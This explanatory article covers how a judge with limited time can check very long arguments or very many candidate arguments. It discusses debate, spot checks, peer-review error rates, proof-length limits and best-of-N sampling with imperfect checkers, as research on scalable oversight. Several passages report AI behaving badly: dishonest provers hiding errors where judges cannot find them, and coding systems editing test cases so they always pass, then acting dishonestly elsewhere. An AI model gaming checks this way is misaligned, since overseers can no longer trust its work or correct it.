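# Checking long or very numerous arguments with limited computation

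## What a limited judge is asked to check

Researchers in theoretical computer science and, more recently, AI safety study verification with limited computation, in which a judge with little time must accept or reject a claim supported by far more reasoning than the judge could examine. The judge, also called the verifier, may be a person, a program, or an AI model weaker than the one whose work it checks. A prover argues for the claim, and the judge cannot assume that the prover is honest. Two provers who argue opposite sides are called debaters, as in AI debate, a proposed method of training AI systems.

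The question of how a judge with limited computation can check long arguments is older than AI safety. It comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on arguments between all-powerful provers that a time-limited judge can check. AI systems now write software and mathematics at length, so there is much more material to check than there was then.

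### Transcripts and trees

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search the literature, exclude every study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. The next step is to pool the remaining studies with a random effects model, which averages them while allowing the true effect to differ from one to the next, and then look for whatever explains the differences. An AI system carries out the plan and records each step for a few hundred studies. For example, it records that it found study 41, that the study was randomised but ran for only four weeks, and that it therefore excluded the study.

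That written record is a transcript. In the formal version, a machine runs for T steps, and its transcript is a string of T bits, where bit t is the one it wrote at step t. The last bit is the answer. For a language model, the transcript is the string of tokens (words and word fragments) it outputs. This match is loose, because a real model also does a good deal of computation between tokens that the transcript doesn't record. Each entry depends on only part of what came before. To check the line that excludes study 41, a reader needs the six-week rule and the line that gives the study's length, and can ignore the other few hundred pages.

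The same review can be laid out as a tree. The root is the claim that caffeine improves learning. Below it is a sub-claim for each study, of the form "this study is correct and supports the claim", and below each of those are smaller claims that the study assigned students at random, that it measured exam performance, and that it contains no clear flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) formally defines such a decomposition tree. Every claim above the bottom level splits into q sub-claims, where q is the tree's width. A rule that all parties agree on beforehand, called the aggregator, combines the q answers into an answer for the claim above, and it must return the right answer whenever all q answers are right. The claims reached after d rounds of splitting, where d is the tree's depth, are the leaves, and a single question to human judgement settles each one.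 The tree has q^d leaves, so a tree of width 10 has 1,000 leaves at depth 3 and a million at depth 6. Because the number grows so quickly, nobody writes out the whole tree, and the prover usually produces branches during the checking.

At the top of the caffeine tree, the aggregator might be a majority vote that accepts the claim if most of the studies are sound and support it. Lower down, it is more likely to be a logical AND, since one failed criterion disqualifies a study. A few wrong answers don't change the result when the majority is clear, but a single one can change the verdict on a conjunctive argument, which fails if any step is false.

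Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a way to convert any transcript into an AND tree. For a transcript of 1,024 steps, the claim that all of them are correct splits into a claim about the first 512 and a claim about the last 512. Each half splits again, and after ten rounds of halving, each claim covers a single step. The tree has width 2 and depth log₂ T, where T is the number of steps. It still has 1,024 leaves, so the conversion alone saves no work, but it puts every step within ten splits of the root.

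### Human judgement as an oracle

Whether a study has a "clear" flaw is a matter of opinion, and nobody has a program that computes that opinion. Complexity theorists have a standard device for this situation called an oracle, a function that takes a question coded as a string of bits and returns 0 or 1 in a single step, and whose workings no one can inspect. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an oracle to represent human judgement and anything else a system can consult but not inspect, such as search results or sensor readings. This lets a theorist prove things about plans written in ordinary language, even those with fuzzy steps, and measure the use of human judgement by counting queries.

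Treating human judgement as a black box rules out some of the strongest checking techniques in complexity theory. These techniques need the code of the program that settles the basic questions, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement in the way the techniques would require.

Real people also differ from the oracle in that they disagree with one another, so the same question can get different answers. One way to model this is to have the oracle answer at random with fixed probabilities. For example, if three quarters of raters would call a study clearly flawed, the oracle returns "flawed" three times in four. Asking more raters averages out this noise but doesn't correct mistakes that most raters share.

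*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, addresses these shared mistakes. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody can list those questions in advance. The size of that fraction depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, while two trained debaters bring them questions that come almost entirely from that 1%. A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no independent right answer. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes supply better answers. That seems right, but it leaves out the questions on which extra effort does not help.

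The model makes two further simplifications. It counts every query of a given length to the box as the same amount of work, although a person may answer one short question in seconds and need an afternoon for another. It also assumes that the provers know what the box would answer, which the 2023 paper acknowledges may overestimate AI systems' insight into people.

### The resources that run out

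The judge's reading time is how much of the transcript the judge looks at. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures it in bits inspected, separately from the length of the transcript, which can be vastly larger.

Questions that need human judgement have their own limit, separate from the limit on computation. In the caffeine review, the statistics might fill a hundred pages that a program can check without asking anyone, while a two-page list of studies depends on three hundred human decisions about whether a flaw is clear. Only the judge's questions count towards the limit on questions. The prover uses what it has learned to predict what a person would say about study 41, which takes no human time.

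The theoretical analysis in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) allowed the provers unlimited computation. Real systems have limits, and a checking method is of little use if an honest prover needs a thousand years to expose a lie that a dishonest one wrote in a second. Later work therefore looks for doubly-efficient methods, in which both the judge and the honest prover need only a feasible amount of computation.

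Even writing the argument down can take too much computation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post that accompanies the 2023 paper, considers a model that has learned an efficient rule of thumb from its training data. The model can apply the rule in a few steps, but a version that a person could check might have to include the evidence for the rule, which could be as large as the entire training set. Similarly, if the human-checkable version of a computation grows as the square of the original, 100,000 steps by the AI system become 10 billion steps in the written argument.

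### What counts as a successful check

Computer scientists ask for two guarantees from a judge, because a judge could meet either one alone by accepting everything or rejecting everything. Completeness means that if the claim is true and an honest prover defends it, the judge accepts with probability at least c, whatever an opponent does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the judge accepts with probability at most s, whatever its defender does. In a debate, soundness also assumes that the opposing debater is honest. The threshold c must be above one half and s below it, but the gap can be modest because repetition widens it. With c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, a judge who takes the majority verdict of 101 independent runs is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

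A completeness failure means people lose the use of a correct answer, while a soundness failure means they act on a wrong one, which is usually worse when an AI system has real responsibilities.

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by the kind of checking they allow. It calls a running time polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and exponential if each added symbol can multiply it. Five classes recur in this literature:

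- P contains the questions that a computer can answer outright in polynomial time, and it stands for a judge who works out the answer alone.
- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and it stands for a judge who reads one complete written argument.
- MA (for Merlin, who supplies the proof, and Arthur, who checks it) is like NP except that the checker may toss coins and may err with a small probability, so it stands for a judge who tests a written argument partly by random sampling.
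- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, and it stands for settling a contest of move and counter-move by working through every line of play.
- NEXP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, and it stands for checking an argument that may be far too long for any judge to read.

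Irving and colleagues give examples of PSPACE questions: how to play Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited, what state a simulated physical process is in after exponentially many steps, and exactly how many primes there are below a very large number.

Each class has a version in which the checker may also query the human-judgement oracle. With the oracle, NP covers the problems whose solutions people could verify by going through a polynomially long argument and making polynomially many judgement calls. The 2023 paper suggests that this class and the matching version of MA are arguably the most important for overseeing AI, because they model a system that proposes a plan and argues, possibly at great length, that it will work. However, a polynomial limit is generous enough that an argument within it can still have ten billion steps.

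### Length and number

A limited judge can face one argument with too many steps to read, or too many short arguments to read them all.

The caffeine review is hard to check both because it is long and because there are many possible alternatives to it. It covers three hundred studies with ten judgement calls on each, so a mistake could be in any of 3,000 places. The judge has all the material needed to check them but not enough time. The researcher could also have written a different review, with a cut-off of eight weeks instead of six, another statistical model, or coursework counted alongside exams. Twenty such yes-or-no choices allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 reviews, any of which might be an argument against the one submitted. Even a judge who reads every word of the submitted review does not know whether one of the others would overturn it.

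Let H be the judge's own check and q the question. With a single written argument, the condition is that there is an argument x for which H(q, x) is true, and the only difficulty is the length of x. If an opponent may reply, the condition becomes that there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) is true. The number of possible replies is then a second difficulty. A reply of 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ such replies, or roughly 10³⁰. The complexity classes NP and NEXP concern the length of one proof, while PSPACE includes problems with long alternations of "there is" and "for every".

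The problem of checking a long argument overlaps with the problem of checking very many arguments. Irving and colleagues observe that long arguments are usually long because they cover many different arguments and sub-arguments, and a book that tries to answer every objection to its thesis has both problems. Still, the judge needs different help with each. Somebody has to show the judge where to look in a long argument. When there are very many arguments, somebody first has to find the decisive one, and the judge then needs a reason to believe that nobody left out a better one.

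### Human judgement as a training signal

AI developers use the judge's verdicts to train models as well as to sort good work from bad. A model produces an answer, people rate it, and training makes highly rated answers more common. Often a second model, trained on a limited number of human ratings to imitate the raters, does most of the rating. Training can therefore reinforce flaws that the raters reliably miss. UK AISI lists limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with biased and context-sensitive judgement. Its research agenda *Cognitive Science* treats limited attention as one source of systematic error in the training signal.

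An output is hard to check when it is a long document in which every passage matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Having lawyers read a whole contract to produce the rating for one training example would be prohibitively expensive. The problem is worse when the author is adversarial. The companion post gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted state laws with a few well-placed phrases that gave him enormous power. Legislators passed them without knowing what they were voting for.

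The number of possible analyses becomes a problem when an AI system chooses which one to submit. Li and colleagues imagine an agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. One unstated rule of the job is that the agent should not compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one. An agent that breaks this rule can submit a paper in which every written step is correct, and a reviewer could check that paper for as long as they liked and find nothing wrong with it.

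*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that optimisation concentrates the surviving mistakes among the errors human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that some AI-generated work may rest on arguments people cannot evaluate at all. This is more an argument about incentives than a measurement, but something similar already happens on a small scale in software engineering. Li and colleagues report that coding systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the test cases so that they always pass. They cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) showing that, in some of these cases, the systems went on to act dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

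## Why long arguments are hard to check

A small chance of error at each step adds up to a large chance of error somewhere in a long argument. A conjunctive argument depends on every step, as in a calculation where each line uses the one before. If each step is right with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, the probability that all n steps are right is 0.999^n. This is about 0.90 for 100 steps, 0.37 for 1,000 steps, and 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 steps.

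In general, an argument of T steps with an error rate of ε per step has no errors with probability (1 − ε)^T, which is close to e^(−εT). An argument twice as long therefore needs half the error rate per step to be equally reliable. For a 1,000-step argument to have a 95% chance of containing no error, the error rate can be at most about one in 20,000 steps.

### Spot checks

A judge without the time to read everything could check steps picked at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of them is wrong, and the judge would recognise the error on sight. Checking 100 steps gives a 10% chance of finding the error. A 95% chance takes 950 checks, which is almost as much work as checking every step.

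Spot checks work much better on a robust argument, whose conclusion still holds despite a few mistakes. Suppose the conclusion fails only if at least 10% of the steps are wrong. In a failed argument, each random check then has at most a 0.9 chance of finding a correct step, and the chance that 29 checks all do so is at most 0.9^29, or about 0.047. So 29 checks will find a wrong step in a failed argument at least 95% of the time. The figures below are for 1,000 steps and a judge who never checks the same step twice.

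| Wrong steps in 1,000 | Chance that 100 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 57 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 29 |

If the conclusion of a million-step argument fails only when at least 10% of the steps are wrong, checking 29 random steps is still enough to find an error in a failed argument with 95% probability. At a minute per step, this takes about half an hour. If only one step is wrong, finding it with the same probability requires checking 950,000 steps, which would take about eight years of full-time work.

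The caffeine review is partly robust. Suppose it reports that 200 of its 300 studies are sound and support the claim, and the claim needs a majority of all 300. If that majority is false, at least 50 of the 200 verdicts must be wrong, and a judge who checks 11 of the 200 studies at random has a better than 95% chance of finding a wrong one. The judge then checks 110 judgement calls instead of all 3,000.

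These figures hold wherever a dishonest prover hides the errors, provided the prover submits the whole argument before the judge picks which steps to check. A prover who knew the judge's choice in advance would put the errors in other steps. But a dishonest prover with a conjunctive argument needs only one false step and has no reason to include more, so the top row of the table applies. In an obfuscated argument, the debaters know there is a flaw but cannot say where, so nobody can direct the judge to it.

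### False alarms

Suppose now that the judge, whether a person or a language model, makes mistakes and wrongly objects to 1% of good steps. If one objection is enough for rejection, a correct 1,000-step argument passes with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Because the judge rejects almost everything, it has soundness but almost no completeness. To accept 95% of correct arguments of this length, it could wrongly object to only about 1 in 20,000 good steps.

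Allowing a few objections doesn't let a judge reliably check a conjunctive argument. This checker raises ten objections on average to a correct one, and often six or fourteen, so the judge can't detect the one additional objection that a real flaw might cause. Counting objections works better for a robust argument. If 100 steps are wrong and the checker catches 70 of them, the judge sees about 79 objections, compared with about ten for a correct argument.

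Another option is to send each objection to a second checker. If this checker is as error-prone as the first but errs independently, it upholds 1% of the false alarms. The false alarm rate then falls to 1 in 10,000 steps, and a correct argument passes about 90% of the time, with only about ten extra checks. However, both checkers must now recognise a real flaw for it to be confirmed. If each independently recognises 70% of real flaws, together they confirm only 49%.

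### When errors are not independent

The figure of 0.37 holds whenever 0.999 is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are right, even if the steps aren't independent. But if 0.999 is only the average reliability of a step, the probability that the whole argument is right could be anything from 0 to 0.999, although the expected number of errors is one throughout that range. The probability would be 0 if every argument contained exactly one error, and 0.999 if the steps in each argument were either all right or all wrong, with one argument in 1,000 wrong at every step.

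Real errors often come in clusters, because a misread definition invalidates every step that uses it. Such clustering helps the judge. Suppose the 1,000 steps fall into ten blocks of 100, and each block depends on one assumption that is wrong with probability 0.001. All ten assumptions then hold with probability 0.99, compared with 0.37 for 1,000 independent steps. If one assumption fails, it invalidates 100 steps, and a judge who spot-checks 29 steps will probably find at least one of them.

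Shared errors weaken robust arguments, though. If a hundred studies are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is almost never wrong. If all hundred rely on the same database of exam results, and the database has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many studies there are.

Checkers can also make the same errors as each other or the author. Two independent checkers who each miss 10% of flaws together miss 1%. If they learned the subject from the same textbook and have the same blind spot, together they may still miss 10%. The saving from a second checker in the previous section also depends on the checkers being independent, which is hard to verify without a set of arguments whose errors are already known.

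### How well reviewers find planted errors

Medical journals have tested reviewers by sending them papers with planted errors. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper already accepted by a journal and sent it to 420 reviewers. The reviewers were split into five groups that differed in whether they knew the authors' names, had to sign their reports, or knew that they were part of a study. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average, with no significant difference between the groups. According to a later review, *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer found more than five.

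Schroter, Black and colleagues tested whether training helps in a larger trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. About 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, agreed to take part. They reviewed the first paper and then attended a one-day workshop, received a self-taught course, or had no training. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after it. On the second paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third paper, the difference was no longer significant.

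*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found, on average, 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors planted in each of three papers, so the false acceptance rate for a planted error was around 70%. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, which more than 60% of those who recommended rejection identified in each paper. They were particularly poor at noticing errors that concerned the context of the study.

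The reviewers' verdicts were better than these detection rates suggest. Even in the untrained group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. Each paper had nine major errors, and a reviewer needed to notice only one or two to reach the right verdict. When a long conjunctive argument has a single flaw, the reviewer must notice that one. If an average reviewer notices a given error 29% of the time, the flawed argument passes 71% of the time, even though the reviewer has read all of it.

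That estimate may be too pessimistic, since reviewers who have found enough errors to reject a paper have little reason to look for more. Schroter and colleagues raise this possibility, and Times Higher Education published a letter from a reviewer who took part in an eight-error experiment. He had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report. The *BMJ* reviewers also knew that the papers were part of a study, which might have made them more or less careful. Detection was also low for another kind of error. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites an editorial's account of a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

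The *BMJ* results also suggest that a reviewer who finds one error is more likely to find others. If every reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each of the nine errors, the number found per reviewer would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. *Keep calm and carry on* reports 1.9 for the first paper. Some reviewers were evidently much better than others, or more persistent.

Adding reviewers helps less than the average detection rate suggests, because some errors are harder to notice than others. Three independent reviewers, each with a 29% chance of noticing an error, would catch it 64% of the time. But if only one reviewer in twenty notices a particular error, three will still miss it 86% of the time.

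### A proof that stood for eleven years

Mathematicians check proofs more strictly than medical reviewers check papers, but they too have accepted arguments with a gap. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map if no two neighbouring regions may match. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood showed that it did not work.

Kempe set aside a region with at most five neighbours, coloured the rest of the map, and then put the region back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of regions. With five neighbours he sometimes needed two swaps. Either swap is valid alone, but the first can change the chain the second depends on. Heawood produced a map on which doing both gives two neighbouring regions the same colour.

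To find the gap, readers of the paper had to notice that two sound moves might be unsound together, which is easy to overlook when checking one move at a time. The paper was only a few pages long, so they did not miss the gap for lack of time. Kempe's conclusion was still true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Heawood had already used what remained of Kempe's argument to show that five colours are enough. A judge who finds a false step therefore learns that the argument fails, but not that its conclusion is false.

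### Arguments that cannot be made short

The judge cannot always demand a shorter argument, because sometimes none exists, at least under the rules of proof the judge accepts.

Kurt Gödel stated the first result of this kind, his speed-up theorem, in 1936. It compares formal systems of increasing strength. The weakest is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The next also allows statements about sets of numbers, the one after that about sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that moving up one level makes some proofs much shorter. For any computable function f, even one that grows far faster than exponentiation, some theorems of the lower system have a proof of length n in the higher system but no proof of length f(n) or less in the lower one.

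Gödel made his claim about proof length counted in steps, but never supplied a proof. Buss (2021) recounts in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that other logicians proved it for length in symbols in 1952 and 1971. Buss (1994) gave the first publicly known proof for steps in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*.

A statement's shortest proof can be much longer in one formal system than in a stronger one. A standard example is the sentence "this statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood that a finite check could refute. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can also prove it by going through every shorter string of symbols and confirming that none is a proof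 of the sentence, but that proof takes more than a googolplex symbols. A stronger system that can prove Peano arithmetic consistent can prove the sentence by the short argument above. The judge can then check a proof that fits on a page, but has to trust stronger axioms.

Logicians construct sentences like this one for the purpose, and a judge is unlikely to meet them in practice. But Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, found the same difficulty in a simple fact. The pigeonhole principle says that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if each pigeon needs its own hole. Resolution is a proof system whose single rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". It refutes a set of statements by deriving a contradiction from them, and many automated reasoning programs use some form of it. For 101 pigeons and 100 holes, the claim that the pigeons fit becomes 505,101 short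 statements about 10,100 yes-or-no variables, one for each pair of pigeon and hole. Haken proved that the number of steps resolution needs to refute such a claim grows exponentially with n.

Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, use a game devised by Pavel Pudlák to explain why. A defendant claims to have housed all the pigeons, and a prosecutor tries to expose the lie with questions such as "is pigeon 7 in hole 12?" The prosecutor has a poor memory, so he keeps notes and follows an instruction book with one page for each set of answers his notes might contain. He may cross out notes he no longer needs, so different lines of questioning can lead to the same page. Any resolution proof can be turned into a book that guarantees the prosecutor a win and has about as many pages as the proof has steps, so if every such book is long, every resolution proof is long too.

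The defendant's best tactic is to place a random quarter of the pigeons in advance and commit to places for the others only when forced to. To catch him, the prosecutor needs detailed notes on at least n/4 pigeons at once. A page with that much detail fits only an exponentially small share of the possible placements, so the book needs exponentially many pages to cover them all. In a single trial, however, the prosecutor can win by asking about every pair of pigeon and hole, which takes 10,100 questions when n is 100. The proof is long because it has to cover every answer the defendant might give, not just the ones he gives in one trial.

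A richer set of rules makes the written proof short again. *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) allows a proof to introduce abbreviations and uses the pigeonhole principle as its example. Given a supposed placement of n + 1 pigeons in n holes, the proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole, and moves any other pigeon that was in the last hole to the removed pigeon's place. This leaves n pigeons in n − 1 holes. The proof gives the new arrangement its own variables and repeats the process until two pigeons share one hole. Its total length is polynomial in n. Haken's result is therefore a limit on resolution, and a judge who accepts definitions as well as deductions can avoid it.

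Cook and Reckhow asked whether any system for proving tautologies avoids such limits. Tautologies are formulas that are true however their variables are set. They defined a proof system as any method of writing proofs in which every tautology has a proof, nothing else does, and a computer can check proofs in polynomial time. A system is polynomially bounded if each tautology has a proof no longer than some fixed polynomial in the tautology's length. They showed that a polynomially bounded system exists only if NP is closed under complement, meaning that whenever the "yes" answers to a question have short checkable proofs, the "no" answers do too.

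Most complexity theorists doubt that NP has this property. A prover can show that a formula is not a tautology by giving one setting of the variables that makes it false, but to show that it is a tautology, the prover has to establish that no setting does, and the number of settings doubles with each added variable. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that every conventional proof system lacks short proofs for some tautologies, but they could prove this only for certain restricted systems. If they are right, then in any conventional system, even an all-knowing, honest prover has no short written proof of some true claims.

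Even when a short proof exists, someone has to find it. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. He thought the time might grow only in proportion to n or n², in which case a machine could take over most of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. Buss argues that this is unlikely because mathematical discovery is hard for people and machines, even when they work together. If Buss is right, an honest prover with limited computation will sometimes fail to defend a true claim that has a short proof.

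## Why large numbers of arguments are hard to check

A prover that cannot find a correct argument directly can write many attempts and let a checker choose among them. Developers often do this to get better answers from language models. Each attempt may be short enough to check in full, but if very few are correct, a checker that judges almost every attempt correctly can still be wrong about most of the ones it accepts.

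### How many accepted arguments are correct

Suppose 1% of the candidate arguments are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are correct, and the checker accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 90 of the 585 accepted arguments, or about 15%, are correct, even though the checker judged about 95% of all candidates correctly.

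In general, let p be the base rate (the share of candidates that are correct), t the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. The share of accepted arguments that are correct is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

When correct arguments are rare, this share depends mostly on f. Accepting every correct argument would raise the share only from 15% to 17%, while halving the checker's false acceptances would raise it to 27%. The same calculation applies when mathematicians triage machine-written proofs.

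If a checker has a 5% chance of accepting each wrong argument, independently of the others, the chance that it rejects all of 100 wrong arguments is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The chance that it accepts at least one is therefore above 99%.

Further checks help a great deal if their errors are independent. A correct argument is 18 times as likely as a wrong one to pass a check (0.90/0.05), so each pass multiplies the odds that the argument is correct by 18. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99 after one pass, 324 to 99 after two, and 5,832 to 99 after three, which is a probability of about 98%. However, only 73% of correct arguments pass all three checks.

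Now suppose that 2% of wrong arguments contain a mistake that every checker overlooks. Each checker still accepts 5% of wrong arguments overall, so testing any one checker gives the same result as before. But out of 10,000 candidates, at least 198 wrong arguments now pass however many checks there are, and at most 100 correct ones do. After three checks, about 27% of the accepted arguments are correct instead of 98%, and more checks cannot raise the share above about a third.

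### Choosing one answer from many

Best-of-N sampling means generating N answers and submitting one of them. In the version defined in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), a reward model scores all N answers, and the system submits the one with the highest score. In another version, a checker only accepts or rejects each answer, and the system submits a random accepted answer, or nothing if the checker rejects them all.

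Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate of the accept-or-reject version. Let s = tp + f(1 − p) be the chance that the checker accepts any given candidate. The chance that it accepts at least one of N is 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an accepted candidate is correct with probability tp/s, as above. The chance of submitting a correct answer is therefore

(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

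As N grows, the second factor approaches one and success levels off at tp/s. For the checker in the example, adding candidates soon stops helping, even though the pool will almost certainly end up containing a correct argument.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance of submitting a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 15.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 15.4% |

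Submitting the highest-scoring answer can raise or lower the ceiling. Iyengar shows that success then tends towards the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores. Suppose again that 1% of candidates are correct. If 20% of correct arguments and 0.1% of wrong ones get the highest score, the ceiling is 67%. If the figures are 10% and 1%, the ceiling is 9%, which is worse than choosing at random among the accepted ones.

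The formula applies to one question at a time, and questions differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested. With thousands of attempts, at least one answer is correct for 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of majority voting, which submits the most common answer, stays near 43%.

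### Experiments with imperfect checkers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Their checker was each benchmark's original unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which accepted programs were actually correct.

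Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when a weaker model had written them. For some weak models, accepted programs were correct less often than single attempts by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so those models could not catch up with any number of attempts. Of ten wrong programs examined that had passed the tests, many had errors of logic or failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and some were too slow.

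They also worked out how many attempts were worth making. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost a fixed number of points, and submitting nothing scored zero. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when the computation used didn't count against the score. Further attempts lowered the score because a model solves the easy tasks early, and programs that pass the tests on the remaining hard tasks are more likely to be wrong.

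*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If a model answers a problem correctly at rate α, the checker accepts wrong answers at rate f, and a fraction r of all answers pass, then the chance that a passing answer is wrong is (1 − α)f/r. For example, if a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 9% of passing answers are wrong when one answer in ten passes, about half when one in fifty passes, and all of them when only one in a hundred passes.

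Iyengar reports an apparently opposite result for HumanEval. Across 17 models, the original tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs from stronger models, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of the 2024 study by Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured how many of the accepted programs were wrong, rather than how many of the wrong programs were accepted.

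Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose that all correct programs pass, and that a strong model writes a correct program 90% of the time while a weak one does so 10% of the time. With the acceptance rates above, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to detect. Anyone who relies on a checker's false acceptance rate should therefore measure it again when a different model writes the arguments.

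*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) varied the checker while keeping the answers fixed. A model with about a billion parameters made 32 attempts at each of a set of school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A single attempt was right 20.9% of the time. Choosing among the 32 with a perfect checker raised this to 77.2%. Reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts at random lowered it to 53.1%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%. A majority vote, which needs no checker, scored 45.5%, so in this setting a checker that was wrong 30% of the time was worse than none.

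Combining many weak checkers can recover much of the loss. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and language-model judges and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver estimates each checker's accuracy mainly from how often the checkers agree, and uses correct answers for 1% of the questions to estimate how often Llama is right.

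| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% |

Weaver's result is the most encouraging in this line of work, but it does not carry over to every setting. Iyengar tested Weaver's published scores on answers from a slightly older model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The highest-scoring answer was correct on 86–93% of the mathematics questions, depending on the number of candidates. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was correct on only about 43%, while using a single judge gave 46–49%. Weaver had scored 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of those questions, so the figures are not directly comparable. They still suggest that anyone planning to use such a system should first test it on questions from the same field with known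 answers.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Weaver's estimates are based on the assumption that, once you know whether an answer is correct, one checker's verdict doesn't help you predict another's. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added checker helped less than the one before, and they attribute this partly to biases that the checkers share on hard questions.

The mathematics answers in Weaver's data show how strongly judges' errors can be correlated. Eight language-model judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, and on average a judge accepted 51% of them. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have convinced six or more judges. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers convinced that many.

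A majority vote among judges makes this worse for some questions and better for others. Voting amplifies whatever most judges believe, so the share of accepted answers that are correct falls if wrong acceptances grow by a larger factor than correct ones. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidates per question, raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

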